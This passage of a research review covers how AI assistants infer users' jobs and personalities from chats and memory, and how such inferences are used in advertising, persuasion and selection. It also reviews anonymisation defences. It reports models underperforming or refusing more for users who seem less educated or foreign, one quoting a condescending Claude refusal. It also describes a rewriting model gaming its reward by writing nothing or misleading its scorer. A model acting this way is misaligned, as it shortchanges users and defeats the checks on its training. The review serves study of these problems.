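Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memory entries as directly grounded in what users had written, based on the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's text. Matching words are weak evidence, because words like "wants" and "the" will appear in any long history. The comparison text also included earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT had written. When the researchers compared entries with only the message that had triggered them, the overlap was 47%.

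A second measure is more useful for separating disclosure from inference. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how well the user's history supported each entry. On a sample of 50 entries, its ratings agreed with the researchers' 94% of the time.

| Rating by GPT-4o | Share of entries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | 1,580 |
| Logically inferred | 14% | 290 |
| Weakly supported | 5% | 100 |
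| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | 80 |

By this measure, most memory entries record what users disclosed, and about one in seven is a reasonable inference. For example, one user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT saved that they wanted to improve their energy levels by changing their diet. Another user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This inference is weaker, because the user might have been choosing music for a friend.

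Some of the 4% of entries that GPT-4o rated unsupported may be correct. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o could not see the file, which presumably contained the name.

An entry can also accurately reflect the conversation but be wrong about the user. One published example is a note that somebody's occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The user had asked ChatGPT to give that person a more interesting job than travel writer, so the person was probably a fictional character. A program that searched the memory for job titles could easily assign this one to the user. The audit compared entries with conversations but did not ask participants whether the entries were true, so the share of false entries is unknown.

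Other companies could produce similar notes with little computing power. Dash and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's memory with open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, using either ten examples or brief training on five users' data. The models took less than half a second per message. Two researchers rated about four in five of the imitated notes as highly similar to the originals. When the models wrote notes for every message, instead of only those ChatGPT had selected, the share containing sensitive information rose from 28% to 32–35%. The team also built a tool that rewrites messages to prevent such notes.

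### Memory without saved notes

The audit covers only the separate entries that ChatGPT saved with its memory tool. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that OpenAI extended memory in 2025 so that ChatGPT automatically draws on all past conversations. The 2,050 entries are therefore an incomplete record of what can influence a later answer. ChatGPT can use a fact about someone's job from an old conversation even if it never saved that fact as an entry.

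Inferences that a model makes afresh from old conversations are harder for users to control than saved notes, which they can read, correct and delete. These inferences have no entry to delete and may differ from one day to the next. Deleting the saved note "works in a hospital" would presumably achieve little if fifty handover notes remained in the chat history.

Outsiders may also be able to learn what an assistant has stored without seeing its notes. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that someone can infer this from a personalised agent's choices, using follow-up questions to decide between possible explanations. For instance, if an agent keeps suggesting appointments that fit around night shifts, an observer could guess that its owner works nights.

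### Provider classifiers and advertising

A provider can also run a separate classifier over conversations to study how people use the assistant or to choose what users see. Studies of ChatGPT use, such as Chin and Richmond's, already sort messages by task on a large scale.

Probes could do this kind of classification with very little extra computation, since the model calculates the activations anyway and a probe adds only one multiplication per number. None of the studies described here shows a provider using probes to profile its customers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to real Claude conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training, but they were checking whether Claude suspected it was being tested, not collecting facts about the users. Running their method on everyone would also take a lot of computation, because it generates about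 500 tokens of description for each activation it explains.

Advertising gives a provider a commercial reason to classify conversations. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI shows ads to users of ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. As of the end of August 2026, OpenAI selected ads by the topic of the current conversation, the user's general location and device type, and did not use earlier chats or memories. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, and have no access to conversations or memories.

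A program that selects advertisements by topic has to classify the conversation but not the person. People often ask for help outside their own field, and an advertisement for website software may suit a salesperson with a broken website. If the provider instead recorded "web developer" in the salesperson's profile, the salesperson would keep seeing irrelevant advertisements for months.

Advertisers can still learn something about an individual from the topics they choose to advertise beside. If a company advertises only beside questions about night-shift nursing, it can assume that most people who visit its website through the ad have asked about that topic, without any report from OpenAI.

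OpenAI also plans personalised advertisements based on a user's activity in ChatGPT, including the advertisements they have interacted with and context from their conversations. Pogorelec reports that users will have to opt in. The system would have much more evidence about a person's job or interests than a single question provides, though it might not need to infer either to choose an advertisement.

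### Agents with access to email and files

An agent that works in a user's accounts can read far more than the user types. Email signatures include job titles, and a calendar can show when someone works and whom they meet. The user's occupation is usually stated in these accounts, so the agent can find it rather than infer it. The inbox also contains the job titles of colleagues and clients who have never used the assistant.

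Coding agents may receive identifying information before the user has written anything. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *user awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, puts the user's account email address in the text the model reads. An agent may also find a name in personal files or in the settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. An email address at a hospital or law firm reveals the user's employer, and for well-known people the model can add what it learned in training. Given a name and a short professional background, Claude recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people in the study.

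Recognising a user can slightly change a model's answers, but the reasoning that some models write before answering rarely mentions the user's identity. In the main experiments with two Claude Sonnet models, an automated check of the reasoning found an explicit reference to the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.8%. The researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have left out some references. Across companies, however, most newer models mentioned the user less often than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, with references in 63% of cases. Users therefore cannot assume that the displayed reasoning would reveal an inference about them.

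*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* showed that an observer could recognise specialised AI tools from the size and timing of encrypted traffic, so encryption does not fully hide a user's occupation.

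## Experiments on acting on an inferred trait

Whether an inference is accurate enough depends on what its holder does with it. Suppose a company treats a user as an extravert and gains G if that is right but loses L if it is wrong. If the inference is right with probability p, acting on it pays on average when

pG > (1 − p)L

In ratings of Facebook users' personalities, GPT-4 placed about 60% of them on the correct side of the median. At that accuracy, acting on a rating is worthwhile on average if the loss from a wrong one is less than 1.5 times the gain from a right one. Advertisers can easily meet this condition, because a badly chosen advertisement costs little more than a well-chosen one. Employers may not meet it, because rejecting a good applicant can be a much larger loss.

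An advertiser's gain also depends on how many people it targets. An advertiser who targets one person will probably gain nothing, since most people ignore most advertisements, but even a tiny average gain across a million people may pay for the campaign. Errors average out only for the advertiser, while each misjudged person still bears the full effect of the error made about them.

### Advertisements matched to personality

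*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by Likes. They used myPersonality data to find pages especially popular with people at one end of a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts. A single Like put someone in an audience, so the researchers must have misclassified many people.

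One campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women. The researchers showed ads designed for extraverts and ads designed for introverts to both audiences. The table combines the results, with costs and profits calculated from the published rates.

| | Matched advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,576,505 | 1,553,488 |
| Purchases | 238 | 152 |
| Purchases per million people | 151 | 98 |
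| Approximate cost | £1,900 | £1,900 |
| Approximate profit | £7,900 | £5,000 |

Matching raised purchases by 54%, which was worth about £2,900 to the retailer. A woman's chance of buying rose from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,600. Matching had no effect on clicks.

In a second campaign, people were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app after a matched advertisement as after a mismatched one, but the effect was clear only among people low in openness. The mismatched advertisements in both this campaign and the first may have put people off, so the gain over a neutral advertisement could be smaller. In the third campaign, which used a company's standard text as the comparison, a calmer text for an introverted audience raised the installation rate of a puzzle game from 0.32% to 0.37%.

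Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software may have produced these differences. For each advertisement, the software separately selects which members of an audience see it, favouring those predicted to respond. The extraverts who saw the extraverted advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the introverted one, for instance in how often they shop online. Showing both advertisements to both audiences rules out the possibility that one was simply better, but not this kind of selection.

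In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers accept that delivery software can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but consider it highly unlikely to explain their results. The effects on purchases and installations also remained after they adjusted for age. But without random assignment, it is impossible to tell how much of the 54% came from the match with personality.

### Personalised messages written by ChatGPT

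Matching messages to personality used to require a copywriter to write a version for each personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) instead used GPT-3 and ChatGPT, with prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In seven experiments with 1,788 people in total, they tested 33 effects of matching, of which 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked most consistently for extraversion and openness, and not at all for agreeableness.

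Only the last experiment compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people based on each person's most extreme trait. For a weekend in Rome, people rated the personalised version 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $58 more. These are small differences of 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant. Participants only said what they would pay and did not have to spend any money. In an earlier experiment, where each person saw only one version of an advertisement, matching improved ratings but had no significant effect on willingness to pay.

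The researchers knew these people's traits from questionnaires, whereas an assistant's provider would have to infer them. If an inferred score is related to people's preferences only through the actual trait, the effect of matching shrinks to

effect with inferred trait = r × effect with measured trait

where r is the correlation between the inferred and measured scores. In an experiment with 471 people, extraversion predicted which of two iPhone advertisements people preferred, with a standardised effect of .29. The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Peters and colleagues found in their chatbot experiment. The last column uses the median formula and assumes that the two advertisements are equally popular overall.

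| Source of the extraversion score | r | Effect of matching | People who prefer the advertisement chosen for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 1 | .29 | 59% |
| Chatbot that covertly assesses personality | .54 | .16 | 55% |
| Plain assistant | .09 | .03 | 51% |

An advertiser relying on ordinary requests to an assistant would therefore gain almost nothing from this kind of matching, but a provider whose chatbot encouraged users to talk about themselves would keep about half of the effect.

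*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites earlier evidence that people also judge political advertisements to be more persuasive when they match their personality. These judgments do not directly measure changes in opinion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which collected such ratings in four British samples of 440 to 804 people, cites a meta-analysis in which the ratings had a correlation of .41 with attitudes or intentions.

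### Political arguments that gain little from personal facts

Experiments that measure opinions directly have found much less benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word arguments on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. It received one to nine true details about some participants, such as age, occupation and party, and false details or none about others. The table gives the average change in support compared with people who read no argument.

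| Argument | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to true facts | 4.83 |
| Tailored to false facts | 3.12 |

The difference between generic arguments and those tailored to true facts could be due to chance, but generic arguments were significantly better than those tailored to false facts. A wrong inference can roughly halve a campaign's effect. If 60% of targeted people received arguments based on true facts and 40% received arguments based on false ones, the average change would be about 4.1 points, so the campaign would have done better with generic arguments. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not help. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may represent demographic groups crudely and write stereotyped arguments that put people off.

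The experiment used demographic and political facts, not personality traits, and only one kind of prompt. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result does not rule out that AI can make personalised persuasion more effective, and they expect other experiments to find an advantage.

A conversation gives a model more chances to use information about a person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers tested three methods of personalisation, including telling the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. On average, personalisation moved opinions a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Instructing the model to provide facts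 and evidence added 2.29 points.

A campaign that already has the data might still want the extra 0.43 points from personalisation, which costs almost nothing per person. But it would gain about five times as much from a better generic prompt, which requires no knowledge of its audience. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

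Other evidence suggests that personal information can make a model more persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human debaters, and significantly more persuasive when it had a little personal information about its opponent. More recent results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did at every level of personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality altered trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

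Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. Matching looks most effective when the alternative is an advertisement written for the opposite personality and the outcome is a matter of taste. The gains over a good generic message have been small or absent, especially for political opinions.

### Repeated messages about exercise

Personalisation might work slowly, by making an assistant seem familiar. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) tested messages that encourage people to exercise. Ninety people each described five moments from the past week, and eight versions of GPT-4o decided whether to send a message at each moment and what to write. Four of the versions used the person's Big Five scores. Participants then rated the 2,345 resulting messages.

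Using personality scores did not detectably improve ratings of individual messages. However, participants who received a higher proportion of personality-based messages rated their messages as more personalised, appropriate and professional, and reported less negative feeling.

Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport builds up over repeated messages. But they did not assign these proportions at random. They depended on when GPT-4o sent a message, which depended on each person's circumstances. People whose week led the personality-based versions to send more messages may also have been easier to please. The study measured opinions of hypothetical messages, so it does not show whether anyone exercised more.

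### Adapting to a trait without being told it

An assistant can also use an inferred trait to change its manner. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, simulated 9,000 conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. One copy of a language model played a user with a strong trait, such as extraversion or disagreeableness, and another played the booking assistant. The assistant was given either no information about the trait, instructions to adapt to whatever personality the user displayed, or the trait's name and description. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

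Two other language models rated the conversations from 1 to 5 and chose which assistant the user would probably prefer.

| What the assistant had | Adaptation to the user | Truthfulness | Preferred to the uninformed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about personality | 2.22 | 4.71 | – |
| Instructions to adapt to the conversation | 2.70 | 4.61 | 60% to 35% |
| The user's trait | 3.40 | 4.54 | 57% to 39% |

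Knowing the trait raised the adaptation score by 1.18 points, while adapting to the conversation alone raised it by 0.48 points, about 40% as much. The researchers did not test whether the assistant identified any traits, so the 40% is not an identification rate. The assistant might, for example, have reassured a hesitant user without classifying them as neurotic. The proportion was much higher for neuroticism (77%) than for agreeableness (28%), and assistants barely adapted to introverts even when they knew the user was introverted.

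A correct label sometimes made the assistant worse. When given the label for a disagreeable user, Qwen3 and Gemini tended to copy the user's hostility. Across all three models, the judges preferred the assistant without the label for disagreeable users by 68% to 32%. Assistants that adapted only to the conversation avoided this problem. Both kinds of adaptation also made the assistants slightly less truthful, with more claims that the hotel or restaurant data did not support.

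All the users were simulated, and simulated users probably show their traits more plainly than real ones. Human raters agreed with the language-model judges 59% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (47%), but both the raters and the judges were guessing what someone else would like.

### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

Assistants can treat users differently without being instructed to. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions when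 the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, while GPT-4 almost never refused.

These models are now obsolete, and few users introduce themselves with a biography. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used more natural cues by adding the same new question to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B then answered as if the same user had asked it. The researchers knew each person's gender, ethnicity and age from a survey but did not give these facts to the models.

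| Question | Some differences in the answers |
|---|---|
| What starting salary should I ask for? | Both models suggested less to non-White users; Llama suggested more to women than to men |
| Should I see a doctor about this symptom? | Both said yes more often to most non-White groups than to White users, and less often to older users |
| Do I have this legal right? | Llama gave women more favourable answers than men; Qwen gave Black users more favourable answers than White users |
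| Am I eligible for this benefit? | Both said yes less often to women than to men |

In some subjects, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men, far more than the 5% expected by chance. With thousands of conversations, however, even a tiny shift in the probability of "yes" can be statistically significant, so this does not mean that half of the answers changed. The largest average salary difference was just over $400, or half a percent of an $80,000 salary. Kearney and colleagues had also selected the medical and legal questions about which the models were least certain, and those answers are the easiest to change.

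A small bias will rarely change the answer one user gets, and that user cannot tell when it does, but it can still matter across millions of users. Some people in the conversations may have stated their identity, so the differences may not be due to inference alone.

Results may differ when the user's identity is stated explicitly. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) gave models explicit descriptions of the user and found that they recommended lower salaries to people of colour and Hispanic users. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying an identity, including names and explicit statements, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. They found that the choice of cue could change the conclusion about bias, and they warn against relying on any single cue, especially an explicit one that real users rarely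 provide.

Current assistants may also adapt their wording more than their substance. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) added personal details to programming requests, and 65.6% of responses contained a greeting that reflected those details. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the final answers than in the models' reasoning, so a user who saw only the answer would often not know that the reasoning had mentioned their nationality.

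### Selecting people by inferred personality

Employers, insurers and landlords make decisions about individuals, so averages are less reassuring. There seem to be no experiments on hiring by personality inferred from chat logs, but the expected number of mistakes can be estimated from published correlations. Suppose an employer wants people in the top fifth for some trait and picks the fifth of applicants with the highest inferred scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the results would be as follows.

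| Basis of selection | r | Selected people who are in the top fifth | Selected people who are below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Requests to a plain assistant | .12 | 25% | 43% |
| Conversation with a covertly assessing chatbot | .44 | 40% | 25% |

Even with the assessing chatbot, the employer would reject 60% of the applicants who belong in the top fifth. The selected group would still score 0.62 standard deviations above average on the trait, which might satisfy a company that hires thousands. With the plain assistant, the group would score only 0.16 standard deviations above average.

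The trait must also predict job performance. Suppose conscientiousness correlates with performance at .20, and the chatbot's estimate correlates with conscientiousness at .35. If the estimate predicts performance only through conscientiousness, it would correlate with performance at .07. The employer would place about 52% of applicants on the correct side of the median for performance. In Dukanovic and Krpan's study of job candidates, chatbot scores did not predict real-world outcomes.

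Selection can also depend on cues other than personality. Kearney and colleagues cite research in which language models recommended harsher sentences for defendants who tweeted in African American English than for those who tweeted in standard English. A model that judges character from wording could penalise a dialect in the same way, even if nobody asks it about race.

### How right and wrong inferences do harm

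A correct inference can expose a person's weakness. Matz and colleagues (2017) give the example of casino advertisements aimed at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. More accurate inference would make this practice more harmful, because the people identified correctly are in the most danger, while someone misclassified as a likely gambler may just ignore the advertisement.

A wrong inference does more harm when an assistant uses it to withhold information. If an assistant concludes from the note about bed 4 that the nurse's husband is a nurse, it might later leave out a basic warning about a medicine because any nurse would know it. He would not notice the omission and could not correct an assumption the assistant never mentioned.

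Acting on an inferred trait can harm a user whether the inference is right or wrong. In one refusal that Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected, Claude told a user that a question's terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it could answer the same question for other users. A user who really lived in a small village would have needed the answer just as much as one Claude had misjudged.

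## Tests of protective measures and of what users expect

A user who wants to hide an attribute from an assistant has to notice which words point to it and replace them with words that don't. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps with 240 American adults, using 32 short comments by fictional people from SynthPAI. Each comment revealed one of the eight attributes from the Reddit experiment, such as location or occupation.

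Each participant read four comments and rated on a five-point scale how likely a model was to infer each attribute. The researchers then told participants which attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it while keeping the meaning.

Participants rated the right attribute as likely or very likely 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five options counted as a yes. Participants recognised location most often (67%) and occupation least often (21%). When a comment revealed an occupation, they most often thought it revealed age. Only 8% recognised all four attributes. Another 14% recognised none, about as many as would by chance. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

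The study also reports a score that gives credit for ruling out the other seven attributes. Participants averaged .58, compared with .40 for random answers. This comparison overstates how well they did, since someone who answered "unlikely" to everything would have scored .50.

Rewriting comments to prevent the inference was harder still. Participants' rewrites stopped a model from inferring the attribute in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's rewrites. Rescriber, a tool that looks for personal details in messages, changed 78% of the comments. Of the comments it changed, it prevented the inference in 24% when it inserted placeholders and in 12% when it used more general words, which is probably six and three comments out of 25. Rescriber's developers did not design it to prevent inference.

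In one comment, an invented taxi driver wrote that "folks respected me driving them around more" after turning 30. A participant changed the ending to "when I gave them rides", which still pointed to the job. ChatGPT removed that clue by writing "when interacting with them".

Wang and colleagues sorted 124 rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but worked least often (37%), while making a detail more general worked 67% of the time and deleting it worked 63%. These rates are higher than ordinary users would achieve, because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites. But the ranking makes sense, since a good paraphrase preserves the meaning that the model uses to make its inference.

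Participants also knew which attribute to hide, but on their own they would first have to notice the problem. If success at noticing is independent of success at rewriting, they would prevent about 13% of inferences (48% of 28%).

### Which inferences people accept

Some people may not want to prevent these inferences. In the same study, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. However, the comments were about invented people.

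Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users about inferences from their own chat histories. A research tool generated the inferences, which covered each person's identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Participants rated 215 of them. They chose about half themselves, and the tool added others that it classified as most sensitive.

Participants were more curious than upset, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise mattered as well as intrusiveness:

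| Participants' rating of the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Even accurate inferences could make participants uncomfortable. Of the uncomfortable inferences, participants judged 22 inaccurate and 15 accurate. One participant had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another objected that the tool had treated a single request as a lasting habit.

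Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what. It averaged 3.75 if the AI platform used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act for the user. Because each recipient was paired with a particular use, it is unclear from the ratings whether people object to advertisers having the inference or to the advertising itself. The difference matters for ChatGPT because its advertisers do not see conversations.

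Participants wanted to correct false inferences and restrict who could use accurate ones. Some also wanted inferences from a single task to expire, or wanted to approve any transfer to another company. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing users the messages behind each inference, but they warn that asking permission for every action could become unmanageable.

Most of these 18 people were daily users, and all were willing to let a research tool analyse their chat history. People who would refuse are probably less comfortable with such inferences. The tool's inferences may also differ from any that OpenAI's systems make.

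### Why redaction leaves clues behind

Redaction is the simplest automatic protection. In their 2023 Reddit experiment, Staab and colleagues used Microsoft's Azure Language Service to replace names, places, organisations, events, dates, ages, other numbers and even words such as "husband" with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring users' locations fell only from about 86% to 55%.

The next table shows its accuracy on five attributes, including occupation, by how hard the annotators had found each label to infer.

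| Difficulty | Original text | Redacted text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most explicit) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 (often needs a web search) | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Redaction helped most when the text stated the attribute or included a name that someone could look up, such as that of a local event. It helped much less when the model had to reason from context. Judging by its percentages, the last row seems to cover only 13 labels, so the drop there may come from a single label. GPT-4 was still right 44% of the time in the most explicit cases, presumably because the tool missed some statements and people who state a fact often leave other clues to it.

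In an invented example from the team's later work, a school principal in Cape Town praises a Belgian beer. Azure masked "Belgian", "students" and "principal" but left "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes", and GPT-4 guessed South Africa. A tool that searches for place names is not designed to mask a word for "yes". In the note about bed 4, Azure would probably mask the numbers and "daughter" but leave "dose" and "drowsy", the words that suggest a hospital.

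### Rewriting by a language model

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, turned the models' ability to infer attributes into a defence. Their method, adversarial anonymisation, works as a loop:

1. An attacking model reads the text, guesses the attributes that the user wants to hide and explains its guesses.
2. A rewriting model receives the text and the guesses, then removes or generalises the words that supported them.
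3. The attacking model reads only the new version and guesses again.

The loop stops when the attacking model can no longer infer the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds. In the beer example, the attacking model cited "yebo" and the coast. The rewriting model changed "yebo" to "indeed" and deleted the mention of the coast, and the guesses became the United States, Canada and Australia. The word "principal" stayed, presumably because the loop was hiding only the location.

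The team tested the method on 426 of the Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 making the final guesses.

| Text | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Redacted by Azure | 66.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4, three rounds | 45.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4, five rounds | 41.6% |

The attacking model's feedback was important. When GPT-4 rewrote the texts without it, accuracy after five rounds was about 10 points higher.

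The remaining 41.6% is partly guesswork. If someone discusses lipstick, a model may guess that the writer is a woman even after every direct reference to her sex has been removed. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* similarly argues that rewriting reduces the evidence but cannot stop an attacker from making an inference. However, GPT-4 was judging its own rewrites, and a comparison with other strong models suggests that it overestimated the protection by about four points in the fifth round.

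Rewriting hid precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could infer only 1.3% of cities but 46.1% of countries. This helps users who fear that a stranger will identify them, but an advertiser may need only their country. Similarly, "works in healthcare" may be harder to hide than "surgical nurse".

Fifty people also rated how well 100 redacted and 100 rewritten texts preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Redacted texts scored .47, while rewritten texts scored .79 after one round of rewriting and .67 after three. The raters considered 88% of the third-round rewrites usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the redacted texts.

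### More privacy for less meaning

Later methods hide more, but they also change the text more. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite texts on a user's own device. During training, the model wrote several versions of each text, and a fixed copy of the model scored them:

privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence)

reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × usefulness

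Usefulness combines readability, preservation of meaning and the absence of invented content. The training then made the higher-scoring versions more likely.

The researchers had to prevent several shortcuts. Without a length limit, the model learned to write almost nothing, since an empty message reveals nothing. When they penalised only the copy's correct guesses, the model kept the revealing clue and reworded it just enough to mislead the copy. A stronger attacking model could still recover the attribute, so the researchers penalised every confident guess, whether right or wrong.

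The table gives results for 723 comments from SynthPAI. GLM-5, a newer language model, guessed the occupations and rated how much meaning remained.

| Text | Occupation guessed correctly | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 1.00 |
| Redacted by Azure | 54% | .94 |
| Rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 in a loop | 17% | .76 |
| Rewritten by GRASP, best overall score | 7% | .61 |
| Rewritten by GRASP, most private round | 8% | .42 |

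Redaction did little to hide occupations. GRASP's most private round removed almost a third of the remaining meaning and hid age and sex better, but it didn't hide occupations any better.

Another option is to mislead the attacker. *IncogniText* (2024) reports that rewriting text to suggest a false value for an attribute reduced leakage by more than 90%. This may suit a forum comment, but in a chat the rewritten text could also mislead the assistant, which may then give a nurse advice meant for teachers.

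Protecting one comment is also easier than protecting a long history. Suppose a user sends 50 messages with clues to their job, and each rewritten message still reveals it with a probability of 7%. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one message reveals the job is

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

An attacker would also get wrong guesses from the other messages, but the right answer would tend to recur. Filtering the donated ChatGPT histories one message at a time also left enough evidence for Llama to infer most users' country and gender.

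None of these rewriting experiments tested personality. GRASP covers eight attributes, none of them a personality trait, and would need retraining to cover others. Removing a few words may do little to hide a trait if the evidence for it is spread thinly over many messages. A rewrite in neutral language, however, might remove some of the tone that models mistake for personality.

### When a question needs the job in it

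The experiments used online comments, which often still serve their purpose after a detail is removed, but a request to an assistant may depend on the removed detail. The following invented request goes through the loop three times to hide the user's occupation.

| Version | Request | Likely guess |
|---|---|---|
| Original | I did three twelve-hour nights on the ward and the last drug round alone. Can my manager make me do a fourth? | Nurse |
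| Round 1 | I did three twelve-hour nights and handed out medication alone. Can my manager make me do a fourth? | Nurse or care assistant |
| Round 2 | I did three long night shifts, partly alone. Can my manager make me do a fourth? | Some kind of shift worker |
| Round 3 | Can a manager require an extra shift? | None |

Given the original, an assistant could consider any rules for hospital staff and the danger of a tired person giving out medicines alone. After the second round, it could still discuss rest between long shifts. After the third, it could give only a general answer about employment. To get better advice, the user would have to restore the missing facts, which would undo the protection.

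Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, try to reduce this drawback. In their method, a language model first identifies a text's purpose, such as expressing a feeling or sharing information. It then lists the clues to each attribute and limits how much of that attribute to reveal, given that purpose. The rewrite removes clues that the purpose does not require.

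On SynthPAI, this method preserved meaning better than the adversarial loop (.98 versus .85), but a model could still infer 34% of occupations, compared with 13% after the loop. On a second dataset, the method matched the loop on occupations (20% versus 23%) and again preserved more meaning. Its success depends on recognising the purpose correctly, and the four models tested agreed only partly with human annotators (.70 to .78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

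If answering a request depends on knowing the user's job, rewriting the request to hide the job makes it less useful. Monteiro and colleagues therefore argue for controls over what happens after an inference, such as whether the assistant stores it and who else may use it.

### Who runs the rewriting model

A service that rewrites messages to hide personal details has to read the originals. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, call this a privacy paradox, because users must give a company their raw text to protect it. The problem is especially clear if someone asks ChatGPT to hide their occupation from OpenAI, since OpenAI receives the original message.

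Running the loop on the user's own computer avoids this, but Duan and colleagues found that small models tend to delete too much. The attacking model reports clues that are imaginary or trivial, and the rewriting model removes harmless text in response. They compare the cost and benefit of each round with the ratio

meaning lost / reduction in the attacker's accuracy

By this measure, GRASP's later rounds lost a lot of meaning for the privacy they added. Up to its best overall score, GRASP lost about 1.1 points of meaning for each point by which it reduced accuracy across all attributes. From there to its most private round, it lost about 2.9 for each further point.

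Duan and colleagues add a third role, an arbitrator, which checks every guess against the text and keeps only those supported by valid evidence. The loop stops when no such guesses remain. Checking a guess is easier for a small model than making one, so the arbitrator can catch some of the attacking model's mistakes.

The models they used need only about 4 GB of graphics memory in compressed form, but they may be too slow. One full round of GRASP took 13.8 seconds per text in Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's tests, so five rounds would take more than a minute, which is longer than most people would wait before every message. Even with local rewriting, the provider still receives the rewritten message and any clues left in it.

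### Warnings before a message is sent

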